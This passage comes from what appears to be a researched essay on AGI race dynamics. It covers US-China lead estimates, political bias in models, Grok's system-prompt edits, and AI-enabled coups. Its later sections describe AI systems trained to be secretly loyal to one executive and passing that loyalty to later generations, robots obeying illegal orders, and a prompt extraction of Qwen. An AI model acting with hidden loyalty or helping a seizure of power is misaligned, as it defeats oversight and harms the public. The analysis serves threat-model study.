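Verification would help both sides trust a bargain. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests tracking how computing power is used. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and few companies can make the best ones, so inspectors could work out how a country had used most of its capacity. They could then try to shrink the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute". This would be harder than counting missiles. In the same collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need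 access to economic and military secrets. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes similarly argues that chips, data centres and skilled engineers have civilian uses, so finding them is not evidence of a secret AGI programme.

Brundage notes that verification in earlier arms control took years of research and negotiation. A winner with a lead of a few months would not have that long, so governments would need to start before anyone won. If they succeeded, they could use the same inspections to verify an agreement not to build the system.

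Another possibility is to make coming second less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the expectation that whoever builds AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is driving an all-out race. It proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic if one happened.

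### How large is the lead now?

Recent estimates of America's lead over China range from two months to two years. In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. He was explaining why he didn't want to open American technology to China, and he cited no measurement in the remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Earlier in the year, The Cipher Brief put the gap between the two countries' frontier models at two to three months, and said people had once assumed it was more than a year. The Tom's Hardware and Mozilla estimates fall in between, at nine months or less, though Mozilla's would miss any model that a Chinese company kept to itself.

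The comparison is different for computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. These figures are older than the others, but they may be more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers run on chips and a country with five times the capacity could run about five times as many. The lag between today's models would indicate only which country reached that point first.

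With the fourfold speed-up used above, a two-month lag would become eight months of progress at the old pace, and an eighteen-month lag would become six years. The uncertainty about the present gap is therefore large enough to change what to expect from the first stage of the argument.

A country's lead also differs from a developer's lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another than any of them is to China. If one of them reached AGI, the second to do so would probably be another American company, starting with much of the same talent and hardware.

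### If nobody pulls away

The earlier example assumed that the winner would shape the future. With a 10 percent chance of losing control, the gap between A's win and B's was 0.36. Let *d* be the chance that the first developer gains lasting dominance if it keeps control, and suppose that otherwise the future is worth the same whoever was first. The gap is then *d* × 0.36, or 0.072 if *d* is 20 percent.

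The evidence suggests that *d* is well below 1, though it does not support a figure as precise as 20 percent. A leader would have to automate research without losing control of it, protect the result from theft, turn it into factories and weapons faster than rivals could respond, get around nuclear deterrence or settle for dominance outside other nuclear powers' borders, and then deal with whoever developed advanced AI second. An intelligence explosion would help with several of these steps at once, so anyone who expects a fast and lasting one should give *d* a much higher value.

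If nobody gains a decisive advantage, several developers will have very powerful systems at the same time. If there are five, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. The others might be able to contain the damage, but the first developer's caution would offer little protection against a careless competitor. Fearon worries most about a risk of this kind. He expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and they would need access to only one developer's system, probably the one with the weakest safeguards.

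## Whether a developer's values pass into its systems

If a developer keeps control of its system and its lead lasts, the system might hold the developer's values, or it might simply follow the developer's orders. These two kinds of system would respond differently to a bad order. For example, if the head of an AI company asked for help rigging an election, a system committed to democracy would refuse, while a merely obedient one would help.

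Most research on today's models concerns their values. Researchers question models from different companies and countries about politics or ethics and compare the answers. These comparisons can reveal how much of a developer's outlook gets into its products, but they reveal much less about what a far more capable system would try to achieve.

### The ways in

Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pre-training*. The resulting *base model* picks up the outlooks of the people who wrote the text. Developers can choose what to include, but many draw on the same parts of the internet, and some of that text comes from governments. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites evidence that widely used training data contains Chinese government positions, which then affect what models write. An American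 company can therefore pass on Beijing's views without meaning to. *Multi-part case study on China’s media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. AI systems do some of the rating too, often by checking answers against written principles. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, and most of the models scored left of centre. He then showed that further training on a modest amount of politically slanted text could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum.

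Some developers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution describes the character it wants its model Claude to have, and tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank instructions from companies that build on its models, and those outrank the user's. Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that the model follows it, and some rules are not public. CEPA, a think tank, reports that researchers prompted Alibaba's Qwen to reveal its reasoning and found a directive to keep answers on China "positive and constructive".

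The quickest way to change a model's behaviour is to edit the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. An owner can do this in minutes without retraining the model.

### Do models take after their makers?

In late 2024, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues at Ghent University and the Public University of Navarre ran one of the larger comparisons, published as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026). They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. Without asking the models for their opinions, they showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and had it rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the description portrayed the person.

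Western models gave relatively favourable descriptions of people known for supporting human rights, equality and minority groups. Across all the models, prompts in Chinese produced warmer descriptions of people who favoured the Chinese state and harsher ones of its critics. American models differed on progressive values, so a model's country doesn't fully determine its politics.

The study's title suggests that a model's leanings come from its developer, but the study's design could not isolate that cause. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so its training data presumably included a large share of Russian text. Its leanings could come from that text or from decisions at Yandex, and Buyl and colleagues say they cannot easily separate such influences.

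One way to separate them is to test the same model before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to pick which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the two answers were usually consistent.

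Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was about as likely to side against China as with it. Afterwards, it was about 18 times as likely to side with China as against it. During post-training, all three Western models tested moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it.

This is suggestive, but seven coin tosses would split six to one or seven to zero about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China; the other three Chinese models finished near neutral or slightly against China. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters. And as Bladon and Bent acknowledge, base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal. The Qwen result is still hard to explain by pre-training alone.

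National differences between models nearly disappear when researchers ask about everyday ethics. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One has 36 statements about matters such as loyalty, fairness and authority, and the other covers whether 19 actions, including divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,000 for the second, roughly half of them Chinese and half American.

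American and Chinese models both answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second survey, the Chinese models leaned slightly less that way, but the difference was only a tenth the size of the overall tilt. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, reduced the tilt only a little. The first survey is a less reliable guide to nationality than it sounds, because even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But all 20 models tilted considerably further toward Americans than those averages did.

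These findings are compatible. A Chinese company has strong reasons to change what its model writes about Taiwan and much less reason to change what it writes about divorce. On subjects that nobody at the company works on, the model is likely to keep whatever it learned from the training text that developers have in common.

### What Beijing requires

In China, the values an AI system expresses are partly set by law. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024, and that the internet regulator audits how models answer sensitive questions.

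To look for the effects, they asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some of the answers were worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

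Censorship of the Chinese internet could produce some of this without any instructions to AI companies, because the models would have less to learn from. If that were the whole explanation, switching to English should have closed most of the gap, but it didn't. The gap was also much smaller on less sensitive topics, which counts against a general lack of skill as the cause. The ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect and refused least, though its academic origins might also explain that. They say none of this proves that the rules caused the refusals.

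In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The absolute rates are modest. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese answers for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, so filters on the company's website cannot explain the difference.

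Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports results only on capability and cost, not on political narratives.

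CAISI has an interest in the result. It is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, greeted the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". The test also checks only for Chinese narratives, so it cannot show whether American models repeat the US government's.

Newer Chinese models refuse sensitive questions less often. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of such questions to current models for the testing company Vals AI. He found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse the official position instead. When asked whether China violates human rights, however, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and began listing the evidence. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published less favorable results in September 2026. On 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba,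 DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 percent of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

These results could reflect compliance with regulation more than the developers' own beliefs. DeepSeek needs the regulator's approval whether or not its engineers believe what its models write about Taiwan. If a far more powerful system needed the same approval, the regulator's values might matter more than the developer's.

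### Grok and its owner

The clearest case of one person's views showing up in a product is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's (New England Public Media, 2025).

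The New York Times then measured the changes more systematically by asking Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research organisation, using system prompts from different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Grok declined in May to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In July, after Musk had complained about an earlier answer on the subject and xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", Grok said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

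By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). The updates therefore did not make Grok consistently conservative, if that was Musk's aim. That month, after the instruction to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised.

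The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses ran without these prompts, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral. So xAI had changed the instructions in one product without giving the underlying model Musk's politics.

Grok 4, released that July, sometimes searched the internet for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), a programmer who examined this behaviour, thought there was a good chance that nobody at xAI had intended it. He quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said because xAI had made it. xAI changed the system prompt to discourage this. A model that looks up its owner's opinion is deferring to him, which is different from sharing his view, and its answer could change as soon as he posted a new opinion.

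### Opinions and goals

None of these researchers measured what a model would do with power. A person who thinks Taiwan belongs to China might do nothing about it, and a model can state that view because that kind of answer scored well in training. To affect the world as the argument about winners requires, a system would have to act on such a view across many situations, including ones its developer never tested.

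The models' opinions are not very stable. Ozerov found that Chinese models generally became less pro-China when he told them a US company was using them, and when he ran them inside software for coding agents. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and led more models to reason about which answer was expected. This is a problem for any study that uses forced choices, including Bladon and Bent's.

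Political leanings can still affect ordinary work. Ozerov found that models inserted terms implying Taiwan is part of China into tasks that had little to do with politics. OpenAI's newest image model did this too, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. A user who didn't check the output might publish the wording. Over millions of tasks, this could influence people, even if unintentionally.

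Nobody knows whether differences between today's models will persist. They could shrink if developers keep training on much the same text, or if more capable systems reason their way to similar conclusions. They could also grow as post-training improves and governments take more interest in it. The experiments show that developers can shift what a model says in a direction they choose, often cheaply. MIRI would reply that control over a model's outputs doesn't imply control over a superintelligence's goals.

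A model trained on another model may also not pick up all of its politics. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Researchers trained a second model on the first, and it answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But Ozerov found that Qwen's pro-China leaning could still show after people retrained the model to reduce it.

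### Who gives the orders

Current models will often take whichever side they are told to take. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested how American, Chinese and Russian models judged historical disputes between countries. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all of them favoured China in almost every comparison. On this kind of question, a one-line instruction affected the answers more than the model's country of origin did.

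If advanced systems obey orders, the outcome depends on who can give those orders. That may not be the people who built the systems, since a company can change owners and a government can lose an election. In May 2025 a single xAI employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt, and Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled it. The same access to an obedient superintelligence would be much more dangerous.

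This can make it matter less who wins. In the earlier example, the future controlled by developer A was worth 1 and the one controlled by B was worth 0.6, a difference of 0.4. If there is an even chance that someone else ends up giving the orders, and that person would be the same whoever built the system, the difference falls to 0.2. If the person depends on the builder, for instance because each developer's government would take over its system, the difference could be larger or smaller than before.

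A system with good values of its own would offer some protection against a bad owner, because it could refuse to help. But if the developer got those values wrong, the system could also resist correction. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tries to avoid this by allowing Claude to refuse to take part in something it considers wrong while asking it not to resist correction or shutdown. Claude's refusal would stop an owner from using it for a coup only if the owner couldn't first retrain it to cooperate.

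An obedient system would also be as useful to a thief who controlled its instructions as to its maker. A system that held its maker's values might refuse to help, but the thief could retrain it. Rozado's results suggest that retraining might not take much data, at least for political opinions.

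## What would differ between an American and a Chinese lead

If the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance, and the system stays under control and follows orders, the future depends on who gives those orders and whether anyone can stop them from abusing that power. The best-known arguments for an American lead are mainly about such checks on power, and they don't require Americans to be better people than the Chinese.

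### The case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner fears permanent tyranny because machines, unlike soldiers, could be built to obey every command. In Situational Awareness, he describes a dictator's AI systems checking every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection, while robot police keep order.

He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a society that can notice and correct its mistakes. If a government had gained permanent control of the world in 1800 and frozen its laws, slavery might still be legal. Abolitionists succeeded because they could argue and organise, and because the governments that protected slavery could lose elections and wars.

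Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. But he thinks the history of similar dictatorships makes it unwise to count on that. He proposes that the United States win the race and offer China a deal once China can see that it has lost. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

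In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, keep chips from their adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would offer AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

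In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, and democracies that are strong in AI second. He says these democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons, but only with great caution.

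The two plans would leave China's 1.4 billion people in different positions. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere would leave the party in charge of them, perhaps with its own AI police. If his deal worked, it would protect foreigners from the party more reliably than it would protect the Chinese. Amodei hopes the coalition could limit what autocracies do with AI, and he considers the stronger view that autocracy is unacceptable in any country once powerful AI exists.

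### Replies to it

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (April 2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong to justify a preference many of them took for granted. He is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what it would mean to align an AGI with "the American Constitution" or "Marxism with Chinese characteristics", and what life would be like for a foreigner under each. The replies contain some of the best arguments on both sides.

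Tegmark attacks Amodei's coalition plan in *The Hopium Wars*. He objects that nobody could control AGI, but he also has an argument that applies even if someone can. He thinks China and the United States could both become vastly richer using "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and that each would gain far more this way than by taking over the rest of the world. If the United States produces a quarter of world output, taking all of it would make the country four times as rich. Growth of 10 percent a year would do the same in about 15 years.

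That is a good reply to anyone who wants to win for the money, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who fear tyranny. A commenter on Tegmark's post thought the disagreement depended on whether loss of control or "eternal authoritarianism" was more likely. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the chance of losing control at 5 to 25 percent and the chance of eternal authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. These are a stranger's guesses, but someone who held those beliefs would have a reason to want the coalition.

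In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei doesn't explain the steps between an authoritarian China possibly taking the lead and China dominating the world. Those steps include how a lead would become power and why Beijing would use that power to dominate. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of imagining "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution". If AI changes everything else, it may also change how both countries govern themselves.

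### How the two states compare

The United States has the better recent record on *minorities and dissent*. China has held about a million Uyghurs in camps and crushed Hong Kong's freedoms. Aschenbrenner adds that its police have brought in the families of people who attended protests abroad. Replying to Tomás B., Jackson Wagner wrote that the police state in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, seems to go beyond anything the United States has done to its own citizens. That claim is harder to defend over a longer history, even though its wording excludes the people the United States enslaved, whom it did not count as citizens. The facts about recent decades are clear enough, but we can only guess from them how the Chinese Communist Party would treat Brazilians, whose loyalty it has never demanded.

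The United States compares less well on *the use of force*. China last fought a large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. The magazine Current Affairs accused Amodei of handing AI to "the world's most lethal military machine" when its commander had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. Still, a weaker country may hold back only because it is weaker, and Beijing openly reserves the right to take Taiwan by force. Someone replying to Tomás B. credited the United States with mostly leaving other countries alone even when it had extreme military dominance. For instance, it didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first and could not have been sure of winning, so its restraint then doesn't show how it would behave with unlimited power.

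*Sharing the benefits with foreigners* is harder to judge. Amodei's coalition would share them in return for political support, and Aschenbrenner would offer them to China in return for its agreement. One person who answered Tomás B. expected China to distribute wealth more fairly, because American productivity has risen for decades while working-class wages have stagnated. Wagner agreed that Xi Jinping seems to believe in parts of the socialist ideal, and mentioned his campaign against inequality, but doubted that this settled the matter. How either government treats its own poor is weak evidence of what it would give foreigners. But foreigners might benefit greatly even if the winner weren't generous. If world output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today.

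Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on *openness to moral change*. Americans can publish an unpopular moral view, form a party around it and try to win an election. In China, the Communist Party decides how far such an argument can go. This difference seems to come more from the political system than from Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of that culture, yet it became a democracy and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. Another exchange on Tomás B.'s post shows how easily people exaggerate cultural differences. One commenter claimed that China has practically no concept of animal welfare, then conceded that this might be too strong when someone pointed out that Buddhists have long regarded animals as sentient. It is uncertain whether moral argument would still matter to whoever commanded a superintelligence, since past reformers usually had some leverage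 over rulers, such as votes, labour or the ability to make trouble.

*Care over safety* matters because it affects whether there is a human winner at all. Amodei claims that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". In 2025 Wagner asked where China's equivalents of the American and British AI safety institutes were, and whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory had resigned over safety. Mitchell Porter replied by citing a May 2024 report in which Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI. A third commenter cited tests by Cisco in which DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 14 percent and Meta's Llama 3.1 blocked 4 percent. All three models are now old, and the American models' results do little to support Amodei's claim about American companies.

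China's political system might make AI development safer or more dangerous. Erich Grunewald told Tomás B. that the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, citing Beijing's recent suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another commenter thought autocrats might be more cautious because they fear any rival power, including a machine. Someone else replied that the Soviet Union had taken many risks with its biological weapons programme. The size of the lead could matter more than the political system. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would give a country time to slow down at dangerous moments, but a two-month lead would not. Since America is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, leaving the Communist Party little time to be careful even if it wanted to be.

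*Lock-in* could make any of these differences permanent. Suppose a free future is worth 1 and a permanent autocracy is worth *w*. Let *L* be the chance that a country's win ends in permanent autocracy. The gap between an American and a Chinese win is then:

gap = (1 − w) × (L after a Chinese win − L after an American win)

If *L* is 60 percent for China and 10 percent for the United States, and *w* is 0.2, the gap is 0.40, the same as the gap assumed between developers A and B in the earlier example. If *L* for the United States is 40 percent, the gap falls to 0.16. If it stays at 10 percent but *w* is 0.8, because life under the autocracy is fairly good, the gap is 0.10. All these figures are invented. This argument for an American lead depends on how rulers would behave once nobody could threaten them, which affects *w*, and on how well American institutions would restrain whoever commanded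 the system, which affects *L*.

### From present conduct to unlimited power

A government represses people partly because it is afraid of them. If the Chinese Communist Party could never lose power, it might let people say what they liked. Drones could stop a violent uprising when it began, so the party would have less reason to punish people for opinions that might lead to one. Someone could therefore want an American lead and still expect most people under a permanent Chinese autocracy to live reasonably well.

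This may be too hopeful. Autocracies that felt secure have rarely given up much control, and freedom of speech is worth less when speech can't change anything. Fear also doesn't explain everything the party does. There are about 12 million Uyghurs in a country of 1.4 billion, so they had no prospect of overthrowing the government when it built the camps. The party may have feared terrorism or separatism, but it also wanted Uyghurs to think and live differently. It could want the same of other people once it had the means.

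How the United States acts now is no better a guide to how it would act with unlimited power. Courts, voters, allies and the cost of war all limit what an American president does, and unlimited power would weaken all of them. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a government already had nearly unlimited power over people who couldn't vote it out. The Chinese Communist Party's treatment of Xinjiang is one. The United States occupied Japan after 1945, rewrote its constitution, and restored its independence in 1952. But it has also held foreigners at Guantánamo Bay for years without trial.

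These examples give some support to the preference for an American lead, but not enough to predict what either country would do over centuries. Porter goes further in his reply to Tomás B., suggesting that the differences between human political systems are almost negligible next to a superintelligence, because neither the *Communist Manifesto* nor the *Federalist Papers* provided for an agent with godlike powers. He thinks the psychology of particular people could matter more than the system. If so, it is a mistake to treat a country's past as a guide to what its superintelligence would do, but we have very little else to go on.

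### From institutions to the person in command

When people compare the two countries, they often compare the American public with the Chinese leadership. A non-American commenter on Tomás B.'s post objected that if a government takes over the project as AI approaches superintelligence, the comparison should be between Donald Trump or his successor and Xi Jinping or his. The commenter thought the best argument for America was that someone would replace Trump in under four years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no fixed date for leaving office.

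This advantage depends on the transfer of power still working. A judge can order the government to stop doing something, but the order only works if people obey it. If AI systems loyal to the president do the work of soldiers and officials, there will be no people in those jobs to refuse the president's orders. Amodei's "main fear" about military AI is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also notes that American law has gaps. For example, the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalty of most citizens.

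Supporters of an American lead give similar warnings. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher wants the United States to treat the race against China as existential, but says that automating the military and the executive without stronger checks would give leaders so much power "that we may never be free again". Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that a country can slide into authoritarianism when it uses national security to justify gathering information on its citizens with AI. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson questions whether elections and legal procedures can keep up with crises that unfold at machine speed.

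A counterargument is that democracies are harder to take over than this suggests. Grunewald lists voters, a free press, the judiciary and non-profit organisations as obstacles to anyone who tries to concentrate power using an early AGI. In the same discussion, mako yass argued that a secret seizure of power would need a team of researchers who were willing to do something illegal and dangerous and could trust one another not to reveal it. A commenter called sanyer replied that those researchers could themselves be AI systems, which the person in charge could order to make later systems secretly loyal to him. That reply is strongest once AI can do the research. Before then, the plot would need human accomplices, any of whom could expose it to the press.

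American institutions would restrain whoever commands the system only if they control it before it becomes powerful enough to do without them. The United States would still have an advantage, because China starts with fewer checks and whoever commanded its system would have less to dismantle. But that advantage depends on safeguards Congress has yet to write, so it is smaller than the present difference between the two constitutions.

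### People who are citizens of neither

The case for a democratic lead is weaker for people outside the democracy, and nearly four-fifths of the world's people are citizens of neither the United States nor China. A Nigerian can't vote in American elections, and the Bill of Rights gives her little protection against what the United States does in Nigeria. American checks on government may still help her indirectly, because journalists can report abuses and some voters will care. Someone replying to Tomás B. observes that most people who argue for a democratic lead are Americans or live in countries allied with America, so they expect to have some say.

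A coalition might give allies a real share in decisions, but in the passage Tegmark quotes, Amodei doesn't explain who would command its forces or whether smaller members could veto their use. Other countries would receive benefits for supporting a policy they might not have chosen. Telos' *The geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence* predicts that the leading powers will impose their technical standards and platforms on developing countries such as Mexico. This could happen whichever power led.

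Ben, another commenter on Tomás B.'s post, thinks a foreigner might be safer under a country that regards its values as local. He imagines a Chinese AI that considers Confucian thought good for China and lets others keep philosophies it considers inferior, as long as they don't threaten it. He contrasts this with an American AI that considers democracy right for everyone and would see the Taliban as a problem to solve even if they never bothered America again. Ben prefers American values but fears that people who believe their values are universal are more likely to try to rule the world. An Afghan woman might prefer the American AI's attitude to the Chinese AI's indifference. The Chinese Communist Party's claims over Taiwan, and over members of ethnic minorities who live abroad, also show that it doesn't always regard its authority as local.

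When someone asked Tomás B. whether he was freer than the average Chinese citizen, he said he wasn't sure how to weigh free speech against low crime and competent local government, and mentioned that his own country has strict hate speech laws. The most relevant evidence may be how each country has treated weaker countries under its influence. Most of America's allies in Europe have governed themselves for decades under its protection and criticise it freely. Guatemalans have less reason to trust America, since the CIA helped to overthrow their elected government in 1954. China has had less power over distant countries, so there is less evidence about how it would use such power.

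A foreigner may also reject the choice between an American and a Chinese lead. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating superintelligence as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Drawing on work by Nathan Sears, it argues that governments failed to deal with several existential threats in the twentieth century because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity. Many people outside both countries would presumably prefer that neither dominated. Amodei warns that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each bloc's people unable to overthrow their rulers. But a small country outside the blocs could at least bargain with one by threatening to turn to the other, and it would lose that leverage if either side won.

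## What would differ between companies, governments and joint projects

If America builds advanced AI first, the builder might be a company with shareholders, a project under the president, or a body that the United States runs with its allies. The type of organisation affects who can give the system orders, who can stop the project, who profits and how hard the work is to steal. It also affects how many people would have to cooperate for someone to abuse the system, though AI itself may greatly reduce that number.

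### Coups with very few accomplices

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, but a leader who could replace them with machines would need far fewer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite an episode from Watergate as an example of a check that advanced AI could remove. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third-ranking official carried out the order, but the refusals had shown the public what Nixon was doing, and he left office within a year.

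Their argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They expect many copies of such AI to be available. They cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates they cite for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, that company could run between a million and ten billion copies. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do about a month's thinking every day.

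Such a workforce could be openly loyal to one person. In one of the paper's scenarios, military officials hurry to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival is rising, and the head of state insists that the robots obey his orders. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Clearer rules would help but might not be enough. It isn't obvious what a robot should do if a president and a court disagree about what is legal, and someone could also feed it false reports about what had happened.

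Loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until the company sold the army a system that secretly served him. Such a system would look for opportunities to act, as a human spy does, whereas a back door makes a system misbehave only in a few preset situations. Davidson and colleagues think creating secret loyalty would be very difficult today without coworkers noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. They expect that to change once AI does the work.

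The third danger is that a few people keep the strongest systems for themselves, perhaps arguing that wider access would be insecure. They could use these systems to plan a political campaign, find loopholes in a constitution, or hack an army's existing robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

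Replacing people with AI systems could make a plot much easier to keep secret. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it, it has about an 8 percent chance of staying secret. If AI systems that never talk replace all but five of those people, the chance rises to 77 percent. Real plotters choose people they trust, so the first figure is probably too low, but replacing people would still help them avoid exposure.

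### Safeguards and their weak points

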